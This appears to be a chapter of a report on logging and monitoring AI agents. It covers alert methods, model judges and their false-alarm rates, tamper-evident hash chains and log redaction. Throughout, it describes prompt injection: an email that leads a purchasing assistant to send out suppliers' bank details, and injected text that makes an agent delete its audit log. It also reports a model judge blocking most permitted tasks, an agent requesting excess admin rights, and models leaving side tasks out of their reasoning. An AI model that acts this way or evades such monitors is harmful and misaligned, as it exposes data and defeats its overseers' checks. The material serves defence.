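Research on logging has focused on what happens inside a single agent. In their November 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues compare 16 methods for producing agent logs. Most record individual model and tool calls, but fewer record how work passes between agents.

Only three of the 16 record permissions:

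- Mishra and colleagues route delegated calls through a shared gateway, which links each action to the authority behind it.
- Pathak and colleagues record which agent sent a request, which received it, and attributes related to access.
- Kaptein and colleagues keep the agent's identity and the steps it has taken, so that software can check its next action against a policy.

Counting the third is generous, because it stores the information needed to apply a policy, which is not quite the same as a list of the agent's rights. Even with it included, three of 16 is under a fifth. The 16 are published research methods, not commercial products, and some had other aims, such as tracking costs.

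Wang and colleagues suggest that logs rarely record permissions because software can observe a tool call directly, but someone has to connect the call to the rights that applied to it. If the log omits those rights, investigators can only guess at them later. One tool in the survey, Watson, reconstructs a model's probable reasoning from its inputs and outputs. The reconstruction may be plausible, but investigators should not treat it as something the model wrote at the time.

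Most of the methods place their recording code inside the agent's software. A smaller group, including AgentSight, records from outside, where it is harder to tell which agent and task an event belongs to. The survey cites only two methods that combine inside and outside records. One, by Vispute and colleagues, puts the agent's stated intention, its evidence and its changes of plan in the same record as the operations that outside software observed. A reviewer can then compare what the agent reported with what happened, which neither kind of record allows on its own.

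### AI use that bypasses every approved capture point

If an employee pastes the supplier list into a chatbot through a personal account, the company's harness and gateway record nothing. The same is true if a programmer uses a personal API key to connect an unapproved agent to the company's code. The provider has the conversation, but the company has no account through which to request it.

The company may still find traces elsewhere:

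- The database log may show that the employee exported 400 suppliers shortly before.
- The web proxy may show a visit to the chatbot's site, though usually not the text that the employee sent.
- Monitoring software on a company laptop may show an unfamiliar agent starting programs and opening files.
- The mail or document system may list an access token that the employee granted to an outside AI service.

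A data export or a visit to a chatbot doesn't prove a leak, because people do both for legitimate reasons. An export followed within minutes by a large upload to a chatbot is much stronger evidence than either event alone.

People can also use an approved account in unapproved ways. Suppose the company's gateway recorded 10,000 model calls in a month and the provider billed the company for 12,000. Retries might explain some of the difference, but someone may also be using a company key without going through the gateway. Giving each application its own key would show where the extra calls came from.

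To make such comparisons, a company needs a reliable list of the AI systems it has approved, which many companies may not have. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 Deloitte report in which only 21% of surveyed companies described their governance of autonomous agents as mature, while 74% expected to use agents at least moderately within two years.

Blocking chatbot sites on company computers prevents some of this use, but employees can photograph a screen or forward a file to a personal phone. The company then has at most a record of the forwarded file. AI features in ordinary office software are another gap, because the supplier's servers may send the data to a model without the company's network ever contacting an AI provider. Only the supplier can record that transfer, so the company has to ask for access to those records when it buys the software.

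## Turning records into alerts

The purchasing assistant's records could explain the leak of 12 March, but only after somebody noticed that something had gone wrong. A company with thousands of runs a day can't have its staff read every trace, so it needs software to pick out the suspicious ones. There are four main methods:

| Method | Input | Output | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | One record at a time | Match or no match | Covers only what its author foresaw |
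| Rules about order and time | The records of a run in order, with times | Pass, violation or still pending | Needs fields that many logs lack |
| Departure from a learned baseline | Measurements of this run and of many earlier ones | A score for how unusual the run is | Unusual runs are often harmless |
| A second AI model | The user's request and some or all of the trace | A verdict, often with an explanation | Costs more, can vary, and may read an attacker's text |

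### Fixed rules

A fixed rule tests each record against a condition written in advance, such as "alert if one query returns the bank details of more than ten suppliers". This rule would have caught the assistant's query at 09:13, which returned details for 400 suppliers, as long as the log included the number of rows. The check takes almost no compute, and the same record always gives the same result.

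Whoever writes an alert rule has to translate a general worry into names and numbers that appear in the log, and small mistakes matter. Kekatos and colleagues sorted tools into types by searching their names for certain strings. One string for approvals was "ack", from "acknowledge", but it also appears in "Slack", so the search misclassified some Slack tools as approvals. Correcting this and a similar error raised the share of successful AgentDojo attacks that their rules flagged from 61.6% to 70.1%.

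Broad rules catch more attacks but also flag a lot of ordinary work. In *StepShield* (2026), a set of fixed patterns caught 86% of runs in which an agent misbehaved but also flagged 78% of harmless runs.

### Rules about order and time

Suppose the company also has an agent that pays invoices, and it allows no payment without a prior approval within an hour. Software can check this only if the rule states what the approval has to match:

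*For every payment of amount a to payee p at time t, the log must contain an approval of amount a for payee p between t − 60 minutes and t.*

In the notation that Kekatos and colleagues use, a violation looks like this:

```text
payment(p, a) AND NOT (ONCE[0,60] approval(p, a))
```

`ONCE[0,60]` means "at least once in the past 60 minutes". The checker keeps a list of approvals from the past hour, searches it whenever the agent makes a payment, and raises an alert if none matches:

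| Time | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Manager approves $500 for supplier 17 | Checker keeps the approval until 10:00 |
| 09:40 | Agent pays supplier 17 $500 | Pass: the approval is 40 minutes old |
| 09:50 | Agent pays supplier 17 another $500 | Pass |
| 10:05 | Agent pays supplier 17 another $500 | Alert: the approval is 65 minutes old |
| 10:10 | Agent pays supplier 23 $500 | Alert: no approval for this payee |

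The second payment, at 09:50, passed because the rule doesn't count how many payments the agent makes under each approval.

Other rules require a later action, such as the agent sending a confirmation after every refund. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes software that treats such a rule as pending until the run ends, because the confirmation may still come. The software can block a call before it runs or check a finished log. It added 0.16 milliseconds per call in the paper's tests.

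A rule about the order of steps can establish that a step took place, but not that its result justified the next step. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) describes a customer-service run in which an agent looked up a customer's mobile data usage twice and found both times that the customer had used 8.7 of 15 GB. The agent told the customer there was plenty left, then charged $2 for more. The run did not violate a rule requiring the agent to check usage before selling extra data.

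### How missing fields cause false alarms

Kekatos and colleagues tested five order rules on recorded runs. Each rule required an approval before one kind of risky action: deleting something, switching off a protection, making a payment, sending data out, or changing a device or setting. In AgentDojo, the rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks, but also 29.3% of the 123 harmless runs.

The false alarms were mostly due to gaps in the logs. No AgentDojo run contained an approval, so a rule against unapproved payments flagged every payment. In the banking tasks, where the agent's job is to make payments, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs.

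The researchers then looked for approvals in two other sets of recorded runs, STAC and tau-bench. STAC contains attacks built from tool calls that look harmless one at a time. In tau-bench, a customer-service test, the agent's instructions require it to get the customer's agreement before changing anything.

| Test set | Average user messages per run | Runs with an approval before the change | Real timestamps |
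|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 1.00 | 0% | None |
| STAC | 2.61 | 0.6% | None |
| tau-bench | 7.08 | 52.5% | Not part of the check |

AgentDojo gives the agent one instruction and lets it finish alone, so an approval field in its log would always be empty. A company whose agents never stop to ask for approval would have the same problem, and would have to change how the agents work before it could use approval rules. Without timestamps, a checker can tell that an approval came before a payment but not whether it came within the hour.

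Kekatos and colleagues list twelve fields that every record should have: time, actor, tool, action, object, recipient, source, approval identifier, session identifier, the state before and after, and a trust domain. Runs with missing fields are better counted separately as undecided, because treating them as violations creates false alarms and treating them as passes hides real violations. A sudden rise in undecided runs could also show that an update has broken the logging.

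One practical strength of the rules was early warning. In 52.4% of successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call, early enough for someone to stop it. In another 17.7%, a rule fired at that call, and in the remaining 29.9%, no rule fired.

### Departure from a learned baseline

Nobody has to describe an attack in advance if software can learn what ordinary runs look like. Wang and colleagues define this kind of detection as identifying departures from normal or expected behaviour. It usually works like this:

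1. The company collects earlier runs.
2. Software turns each run into measurements, such as the number of calls to each tool and the length of the results.
3. A statistical model learns which combinations are usual. Many detectors also learn from labelled examples of attacks.
4. The detector gives each new run a score and raises an alert if the score passes a threshold.

The detector measures how unusual a run is, not whether anyone authorized it. If the purchasing assistant normally looks up one or two suppliers and writes to known addresses, a run that looks up 400 suppliers and writes to a new address would get a high score. A legitimate request to tell all 400 suppliers about a new invoicing address would also get a high score.

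*Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes a stricter version that blocks any action inconsistent with known legitimate runs. The check compares where each of the action's arguments came from, such as the user's prompt or an untrusted document, so it needs the provenance records described earlier.

Detectors trained on tool-call logs work much better when the logs include the text of arguments and responses. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, trained such detectors and measured how well they ranked attacked runs above harmless ones, using AUROC, a scale on which 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Detectors given only tool names, response lengths and a code computed from the arguments scored about 0.64. Detectors given the text scored 0.89 or more. OpenTelemetry's default spans omit that text, so a company that relies on them would be limited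 to roughly the weaker kind of detector.

A detector that does well in testing may not work as well on a company's own agents. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) trained five detectors on one test set and tried them on another, where none did better than guessing. In the first set, the string "2026" appeared in 74% of ordinary training runs but under 5% of attacked ones, so a detector could score well by learning quirks of how the data was generated.

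New tools can also cause false alarms. When the researchers hid all the tool names, as if every tool were new, the share of harmless runs that one detector flagged rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. Training the detector with some names hidden at random kept that share at 7% or below. A company should expect a burst of false alarms when it gives an agent new tools, unless it has trained the detector to handle unfamiliar ones.

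### A second model as judge

A model judge is a separate AI model that reads the record of a run and decides whether the agent's actions fit its task. In the purchasing assistant's case, a judge could flag 400 sets of bank details as unnecessary for answering mail about delivery dates, even if nobody had written a rule about bank details. In *StepShield*, a model judge did much better than the fixed patterns, catching 95.4% of misbehaving runs and flagging 5.6% of harmless ones.

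Abbasi and colleagues tested AlignmentCheck, a published set of instructions for such a judge. The judge is given the user's request and the agent's actions so far, and decides whether the latest action pursues a goal the user did not set. Unlike the trained detectors, it worked on both test sets, but its false alarm rate varied widely. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, it caught 88.3% of successful AgentDojo attacks and flagged 3.8% of harmless runs. On the other test set, it flagged 31.3% of harmless runs, some of which were deliberately made hard to tell from attacks.

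Model judges are already in everyday use. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a model that checks the coding agent's tool calls and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic compared it with human approval by showing one dangerous command to each of 1,053 paid testers. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while the model blocked 89%. The testers also became less careful, rejecting about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only 5% after 50 or more requests.

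The testers were not working on their own code, so they may have been less careful than usual. However, users of the real product approve 97% of permission requests. Anthropic does not give the model's false positive rate, which would help show how often it interrupts legitimate work.

Anthropic also improved the model by giving it more information, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo Research, an outside company, inserted synthetic attacks into coding runs, and the model missed 12% of them before the change and 7% after. Uploading code may be routine if the repository is private but a leak if it is public, and the model can't tell which from a record that names only the command.

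### Why most alerts are false when attacks are rare

Recall and the false positive rate don't show how many alerts will be real. That depends on how common attacks are. Suppose a company's agents complete a million runs a day, of which ten are malicious, and its detector has 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate:

- True alerts: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- False alerts: 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

Only about one alert in 1,050 is real. The share of alerts that are real is called precision:

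```text
                         m × recall
precision = --------------------------------------
            m × recall + (1 − m) × false positive rate
```

Here *m* is the share of runs that are malicious, in this case 10 in 1,000,000, or 0.00001. The next table shows the results at lower false positive rates and how long staff would need to check the alerts at five minutes each.

| False positive rate | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Precision | Staff time a day |
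|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5 | 10,000 | 0.095% | 834 hours |
| 0.01% | 9.5 | 100 | 8.7% | 9 hours |
| 0.001% | 9.5 | 10 | 49% | 1.6 hours |

At a false positive rate of 1%, the company would need more than a hundred people to check alerts. At 0.01%, one or two people could check them, even though more than nine in ten alerts would still be false. Raising recall to 100% would add only half a true alert a day.

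Published tests rarely reflect these conditions. In eleven evaluations of agent detectors that Abbasi and colleagues examined, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test runs, and none of the evaluations varied that share. In *StepShield*, 8.1% of runs were bad, and about 60% of the judge's alerts were correct. If ten of a million daily runs were malicious, the same judge would produce about 56,000 false alerts a day.

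Precision also depends on how closely the harmless runs resemble attacks. One of Abbasi and colleagues' detectors flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs and 38.7% of harmless runs that were hard to tell from attacks. If 2% of all runs were attacks, 11.7% of the runs it flagged would be attacks if the harmless runs were all ordinary, but only 3.9% if they were all hard to tell from attacks. A company whose agents often send bulk mail or delete old files can expect precision closer to the lower figure.

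A false positive rate of 0.01% is also hard to verify. Even if a detector raised no false alarms, the company would need to test about 30,000 harmless runs to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 0.01%. The studies in this section used far fewer, often one or two hundred, so they can't show whether any method is accurate enough for a million runs a day. A company can get better evidence by running a detector on its own traffic for a few weeks before turning on alerts.

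Requiring two tests to agree can reduce false alarms. If each test flags 95% of malicious runs and 1% of harmless ones, and their errors are unrelated, both will flag about 90% of malicious runs and only 0.01% of harmless ones. In practice their errors are often related. For example, a harmless bulk mailing could set off both tests. The reduction in false alarms will therefore usually be smaller.

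### Using cheap rules to decide when a model should look

Having a model judge every action is expensive. Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, reduce the cost by using simple rules to choose which actions the model examines:

1. Before each action, software compares it with a list of rules. Some rules test only the action, while others look for a sequence, such as sensitive data entering the conversation followed by an outgoing transfer.
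2. If a rule matches, a model reads the task and the recent part of the trace, and rates the action benign, suspicious or malicious.
3. One malicious rating, or three suspicious ones, flags the run. The system then blocks the action and stops the agent.

The researchers used Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge. They also had it revise the rules and the judge's instructions over five rounds, using 80 runs with known outcomes. They then tested the system on 149 recorded runs of office tasks, 81 of them harmful.

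| Method | Recall | False positive rate | Model checks per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model checks every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Rules choose, before revision | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Rules choose, after revision | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The revised system used 69% fewer tokens than checking every action, but it missed more harmful runs. It seems to have halved the false positive rate, but the difference is only four runs out of 68. It also flagged 24.2% of the 33 harmless runs in a separate set, so its false positive rate remains uncertain.

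The recall figure also includes cases where the judge gave no verdict. The judge was a commercial model whose provider sometimes refused to process a trace that contained harmful material, and the researchers counted each refusal as a detection. In one case the refusal depended on the word "silently" in the agent's task. Of the revised system's 59 detections, 14 rested only on a refusal, and without them recall could be as low as 55.6%. It makes sense for a person to review a trace after a refusal, but a company should record refusals separately from verdicts.

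Checking every action caught ten harmful runs that the revised system missed. In five of these, the rules had skipped the important action. Two of the skipped actions were browser clicks, which the log identified only by the page element's number. If the log had included the button's text, a rule could have tested that text.

### Writing a reusable ledger of each run

After an incident, a company may want to check months of old runs against a new rule. Normally a model would have to reread every trace for each new rule. In Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues' *Write Once, Check Many* (2026), a model reads each trace once and writes a ledger, a short factual account of what the agent did. The model writes the ledger without seeing the later rules and is instructed to leave out judgements. A second model then checks the run against each new rule using only the ledger.

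An entry in the purchasing assistant's ledger might read, "The assistant retrieved the bank details of 400 suppliers and sent them to records@outside.example. The address came from an email, and the clerk had not mentioned it." If the company later banned messages to addresses that the user had not mentioned, a model could find the violation from this entry.

The researchers tested the method on 900 recorded runs from three test sets. In SHADE-Arena, where half of the agents carried out a hidden side task, checking one run against eight rules took 45,000–50,000 tokens, including those used to write the ledger. Rereading the trace for each rule took 240,000. For a single rule, the ledger took slightly more tokens than rereading (34,000 compared with 30,100), but it took fewer for two or more rules.

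Ledgers also made a small model more accurate. The researchers tested rules that combine several facts, such as the ban on unmentioned addresses, and limited the false positive rate to 10%. The table shows the share of violations each method caught.

| What the model read | Recall |
|---|---|
| Small model, ledger | 60% |
| Same small model, full trace | 6% |
| Larger model, full trace | 45% |

A method that misses 40% of violations and flags up to 10% of compliant runs is unsuitable for daily alerts on a million runs. It is more useful for choosing which old runs to examine first.

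The ledgers worked poorly when the evidence was in long files or command outputs, or when a rule concerned the content of a message. In a telecom test where customers also operated tools, the ledgers often omitted who had taken an action, which caused most of the false alarms for one rule. Every later check misses any fact the ledger omits, so Nagarajan and colleagues advise companies to keep the original traces.

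A company may not need a model to write the ledger if its log already contains the full arguments of each tool call. In the customer-service tests, a plain script that listed each call and its arguments was the cheapest method and the most accurate for rules about a single action. It was no better than guessing for rules that combined several facts.

### Choosing between fixed rules and model judges

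Fixed rules work best where a company can write down its procedure. Xiao and colleagues tested this on customer-service tasks, some allowed by the written procedure and some forbidden. They compared the same agent on its own, with rules on the order of its calls, and with a model that judged each call.

| Supervision | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
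| None | 91% | 32% | None |
| Order rules | 90% | 98% | 0.135 seconds |
| Model judge | 24% | 98% | 1.34 seconds |

The model judge prevented as many forbidden actions as the rules but also blocked most legitimate work. The comparison favours the rules because the researchers derived them from the same procedures the test used for scoring. All three researchers are at Sponsio Labs or the University of California, Berkeley, and their software grew out of a Sponsio product. Still, the result is good evidence that a company shouldn't use a model to check something a rule can state exactly.

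Many requests aren't covered by a written procedure. Anthropic describes a case in which someone asked Claude for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control. A model judge detected the mismatch and blocked the assignment. A rule could forbid that particular role, but a general check has to compare what the request means with what the role allows.

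A model judge could be influenced by the same untrusted text as the agent it is checking. A judge given the full trace of the purchasing assistant's run also reads the hidden paragraph from the email. AlignmentCheck reduces this risk by leaving out tool results. The judge then can't see that the address came from an email, but the harness can supply that fact without the email's wording, for example as "address found only in untrusted item 3". Some risk remains because tool arguments can still contain copied text.

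A judge can also give different answers to the same check. When Abbasi and colleagues repeated about 500 checks with each of two models, the answers matched 97% of the time. An investigator who wants to know why a run passed therefore needs the judge's original output rather than a rerun, along with the model version and the instructions and material it received.

Combining several methods finds more problems than using any one of them alone. Huang examined 456 customer-service runs, and the test's own scoring failed 231 of them for not achieving the right result. Adding rules raised the number of flagged runs to 391, adding a check on whether the agent's information supported its actions raised it to 401, and adding a trained detector raised it to 407. The detector, which had learned from the test's scores, missed all 30 runs in which an agent restored a phone line whose contract had ended,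 but a rule caught them all.

However, more flags are not always better. Of the 456 runs, 452 broke a rule against combining ordinary text and a tool call in the same message, so Huang left that rule out of these totals. A company should likewise remove or demote rules that nearly every run breaks. The 49 runs that no method flagged may still contain violations that the methods could not detect.

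It makes sense to use fixed rules for clear limits, such as who may receive bank details, and a model to judge actions the rules leave open. Claude Code works roughly this way, applying permission rules before the model judge. A company should not let the model overrule a rule's refusal, because that would bring back the risk from untrusted text.

### The model's written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a company can record this text if the model's provider makes it available. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) points out that a monitor can examine this reasoning before an action takes place. The reasoning can also help explain the action afterwards. The purchasing assistant's input record could not show which text had led to the database query. A line of reasoning such as "the email asks for all suppliers' bank details, so I will look them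 up" would point to the email, and an investigator could check this against the stored copy.

Such text is usually better evidence than an explanation given after the event, as in the Replit case. In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026), monitors that saw only the final answers detected much less than monitors that read the reasoning. Some answers left out an influence that appeared in the reasoning. The examples came from a small experimental model, so the difference may not be the same size in commercial models.

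A model's written reasoning can be incomplete. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) reports that a specially trained model sometimes did a side task without mentioning it in its reasoning, even though nobody had told it to hide the task. Training for other purposes can also change what a model writes down. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) explains that some newer designs do part of their reasoning in internal numerical states, which leave no readable text to log.

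If an AI system's reasoning states a plan to send out bank details, that is a good reason for an alert. Reasoning that mentions no such plan is weak evidence that a run was harmless, so the company still has to check the tool call itself, including the recipient and the data in the message.

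## Storing logs: tampering, privacy and cost

An agent may be able to delete the records that its monitors and investigators depend on. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked to summarize customer feedback. Injected text makes the model request a single database command that reads the table of users and then deletes the table containing the audit log. If the agent's account has permission to change that table, the record of the theft is deleted with the rest of the log.

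The log should be kept in a store that the agent can't write to, even to add records, because a manipulated agent could insert an approval that nobody gave. The harness, or preferably a separate program on another machine, should write the records, using credentials that can add a record but not change or delete one.

### How a hash chain works

An intruder with an administrator's password may still be able to edit the log. A hash chain makes such edits visible. The fingerprint of each record covers both its own content and the fingerprint of the record before it:

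```text
fingerprint(n) = SHA-256( content(n) + fingerprint(n − 1) )
```

SHA-256 is a standard function for calculating fingerprints, and nobody has published a practical way to find two inputs that produce the same one. Here are three records from the purchasing assistant's run, with invented fingerprints shortened to four characters:

| No. | Content | Previous fingerprint | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
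| 1 | 09:13, query for 400 suppliers' bank details | 0000 | 5c2e |
| 2 | 09:14, message to records@outside.example | 5c2e | a917 |
| 3 | 09:15, memory written | a917 | 30db |

Suppose an intruder changes the recipient in record 2 to a genuine supplier. The new content produces the fingerprint e64b, which doesn't match the stored a917. If the intruder replaces a917 with e64b, record 2 passes the check but record 3 fails:

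| No. | Content | Previous fingerprint | Fingerprint | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unchanged | 0000 | 5c2e | Pass |
| 2 | 09:14, message to a genuine supplier | 5c2e | e64b | Pass |
| 3 | Unchanged | a917 | 30db | Fail: record 2 now has e64b |

To hide the edit, the intruder must recalculate record 3 and every record after it. This is easy for someone who can rewrite the whole log. The prototype in *Soei* (Khan and Kumar K S, 2026) checks about 126,000 chained records a second. Recalculating records takes roughly the same work as checking them, so an intruder could rebuild a chain of a million records in about eight seconds.

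The company therefore needs to keep some of the fingerprints where the intruder can't reach them. If it had sent the fingerprint 30db to an outside auditor at 09:16, the rebuilt chain would not match the auditor's copy. The logging software can also sign each record with a secret key, so nobody without the key can produce a valid replacement. In *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (2026), signing a record took about 0.023 milliseconds and checking the signature took about 0.067.

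### What a valid chain does not prove

An intruder can delete records from the end of a chain and leave the rest valid. The log in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) revealed changes to a record's time, tool or signature, but not deletions from the end, because nothing recorded how long the chain should be. If the company sent the number of records and the latest fingerprint to an outside system every minute, an intruder could delete at most the last minute's records unnoticed.

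A valid chain also does not prove that the software recorded every event. If the harness fails to record an upload, the chain shows no gap. To find such omissions, the company has to compare its log with another system's, such as the mail server's. *Mandato* (2026) sets out a plan to measure them by deliberately interrupting the logging system, then counting how many of the calls that reached the tools have a log record.

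A valid fingerprint doesn't guarantee that a record is true, because a compromised harness can write a false record that still has a valid fingerprint. The company itself could also keep two valid chains and show one to a customer and the other to an auditor.

### The Agent Flight Recorder and AEGIS

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, describe a system designed for disputes in which neither side trusts the other's log. It protects the records in three layers:

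1. A hash chain links the records in order.
2. After every 100 records, the software combines their fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one fingerprint remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree. To prove that a record belongs to the batch, the company needs to show only that record and seven other fingerprints.
3. The software combines this fingerprint with the previous batch's and publishes the result on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers copy.

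The researchers tampered with a log of 10,000 records at ten positions. The table shows how often each set of layers revealed the tampering.

| Tampering | Chain only | Chain and batches | All three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a record | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting a record | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Changing the order | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Presenting two versions | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain alone detected edits and deletions at every record except the last, which has no later record to reveal the change. Presenting two versions of the log became detectable only after publication, because each version was internally consistent.

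They also measured the overhead on simulated agent activity:

| Log | Median time per record | Size per record |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text log | 20.3 microseconds | 272 bytes |
| With structured fields and a chain | 48.2 microseconds | 477 bytes |
| With all three layers | 47.6 microseconds | 512 bytes |

The two chained logs took nearly the same time. Closing a batch takes longer, about 30 milliseconds, but happens only once per 100 records. At the fees the researchers assumed, publishing the fingerprints of 100,000 records would cost about $2.30 on a network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself.

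Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain and storage that doesn't allow overwriting sufficient for internal audits, so most companies don't need a blockchain. They state that their system protects the records it receives but doesn't guarantee that it receives every event. They also say that nobody can trust records written after an intruder takes over the machine.

Before each tool call, AEGIS searches the arguments for signs of an attack, applies the company's policies, and can hold the call for a person to approve. It then signs the record and adds it to a hash chain. In a test of 1,000 calls, this added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. The median is over 170 times the Flight Recorder's, but it includes the checks and a round trip to a server, and the other measurements suggest that signing and chaining account for little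 of it. Both delays are small compared with a model call that takes a second or more.

Yuan and colleagues also tested AEGIS as a filter. It blocked all 48 attacks in their own collection and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls. AEGIS does not check or record calls that bypass its code.

### Text planted in logs

A log that nobody has altered can still contain hostile text, because logs record what outsiders send. A web server may log the web address a stranger requested, and an agent's log may contain the emails the agent read. If a company uses an AI tool to search its logs for problems, any text planted there becomes part of the tool's prompt.

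In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues showed that outsiders could use planted records to mislead AI agents that manage IT systems into damaging those systems. Their defence cleans the records before the agent reads them, which is practical because the records have a regular structure and contain little text written by users. In their experiments, the defence reliably blocked the attacks without making the agents worse at their normal work.

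Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, tested NeMo Guardrails as a defence against text planted in logs. The software has a model check each log entry before the main model reads it, then check the main model's answer. The test used 200 entries containing planted text and 1,000 ordinary ones.

| Defence | Planted text caught | Ordinary entries wrongly blocked | Median time |
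|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 25.0% | 0% | 0.31 seconds |
| NeMo Guardrails | 94.5% | 0.1% | 14.14 seconds |
| Small model first, full checks only if it is suspicious | 58.0% | 0% | 0.18 seconds |

The planted text came from public collections of prompts written to make chatbots produce harmful content. Text written specifically to mislead a security tool might look much more like an ordinary log entry, so the 94.5% may not apply to it. A company with millions of entries a day could hardly spend 14 seconds on each.

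Koutidis and colleagues also limit what a misled model can do. It can only choose from a short list of actions, such as blocking a network address or quarantining a file, and ordinary software builds the command and checks its arguments. The model could still choose to block the wrong address, so a person should approve actions that would interrupt important services.

### Why a full log is a target

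The purchasing assistant's full log for 12 March contains the bank details of 400 suppliers in the query result, the outgoing message and every later prompt of that run. A thief who can't get into the supplier database could read them in the log.

Khan and Kumar K S examined the stored records of 45 real coding-agent sessions. In 16 sessions, they found strings that looked like passwords or access tokens, across 1,326 records. They were highly confident that 208 of the matches were copies of just five different tokens. Deleting a secret from a log can therefore mean finding dozens of copies, and the company should also replace the token.

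In January 2025 the security company Wiz found that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, had left a database open on the internet without a password. It contained more than a million log lines, including users' chats and secret keys.

Data-protection law applies to logs as well as to the systems they describe. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis and a specific purpose for keeping personal data. It must keep no more than that purpose requires, for no longer than necessary, and must protect the data. People can ask for copies of data about them and, in many cases, for its deletion. Other laws set minimum retention periods for some logs, so a company can't delete everything quickly.

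*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that detailed logs can show employees' actions and private records to developers or auditors who don't need them. It recommends access based on role and a way to extract only the evidence needed for a dispute. The company should also log who reads the logs.

### What redaction removes and what it leaves

Redaction means removing or replacing sensitive parts of a record. Khan and Kumar K S's software does this before storing the record. It keeps only approved fields, which exclude prompts and tool outputs, and replaces anything that looks like a credential. This keeps the secrets it detects out of the log, but anything it removes by mistake is also lost.

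Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where the Evidence Lives*, measured how redaction affects both privacy and investigation. They ran 240 data-processing jobs for invented customers, 210 of them with a planted fault, and prepared several versions of each job's trace for sharing. One program used the trace to try to repair the fault, and another tried to pick out the customer from a list of 32.

In one job, the output should have contained 64 records belonging to customer A, but it contained 16 belonging to customer B. An engineer has to know that the two customers are different to find this fault, but doesn't have to know who they are.

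| What the trace contains | Correct output after attempted repair (of 210) | Customer's identity exposed (of 240) | Customer singled out (of 240) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 210 | 240 | 65 |
| Text with recognizable identifiers replaced | 140 | 163 | 225 |
| Text with sensitive fields removed | 140 | 226 | 221 |
| Counts, settings and other metadata only | 115 | 0 | 0 |
| Metadata plus comparisons, such as "no record belongs to the requested customer" | 210 | 0 | 0 |
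| Text with consistent pseudonyms within each job | 210 | 0 | 0 |

Twenty of the 210 faulty jobs produced correct output without any repair, so the metadata alone enabled 95 repairs out of a possible 190.

Ordinary redaction did badly on both counts. It removed the customer names needed to see the mismatch but missed encoded copies, such as an email address inside a notification. It even made the customer easier to single out. The full trace often exposed other customers too, so the matching program found several equally good matches, and redaction removed many of the competing ones.

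Comparisons and pseudonyms worked much better than ordinary redaction, but comparisons require someone to anticipate what an investigator will ask. When Xu and colleagues tried a second, independently written repair program on 42 faulty jobs, it succeeded in all 42 with pseudonyms, 39 with comparisons and 28 with each form of ordinary redaction. The pseudonym software could recognize every encoding used in the test, so it might miss identifiers that are encoded differently in a real company's logs.

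Counts in a trace can identify people too. An attacker who knew how many records each customer had could single out the right customer in 97 of the 240 jobs, whichever version of the trace they had. Removing certain counts from the version with comparisons stopped this attack, and the first program could still make all its repairs.

### Keyed fingerprints and deletion

A company can store a fingerprint of an account number instead of the number itself. An investigator who has a suspicious number can then check whether it appears in the log. But a plain fingerprint is easy to reverse when there are few possible values. There are only ten billion ten-digit numbers, so a thief with a fast computer could calculate the fingerprint of each one and look for a match.

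A keyed fingerprint prevents this by including a secret key in the calculation, so the thief can't test guesses without the key. Shah and Kathrotia suggest using keyed fingerprints for fixed identifiers and keeping the full text in an encrypted or access-controlled store. The company must keep the key away from the log. As long as the company can use the key to link a fingerprint to a person, the fingerprint is still personal data under the GDPR.

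If every run uses the same key, a supplier's account number always has the same fingerprint. An investigator can then connect two runs that involved that supplier, but so can anyone else who reads the log. Using a different key for each run prevents everyone, including the investigator, from connecting runs this way.

Fingerprints also allow a company to delete content without breaking a hash chain. Bindschaedler and colleagues chain small records that contain the content's fingerprint, the tool name and the time, and store the encrypted content separately. If the company deletes the text of the 09:14 message, the chain still passes its checks. An investigator can still prove that the assistant sent a message, but can no longer read it in the log.

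If the deleted content was short, such as "approved", someone could guess it and check the guess against the remaining fingerprint. The company can prevent this by adding random characters to the content before calculating the fingerprint, then deleting them along with the content.

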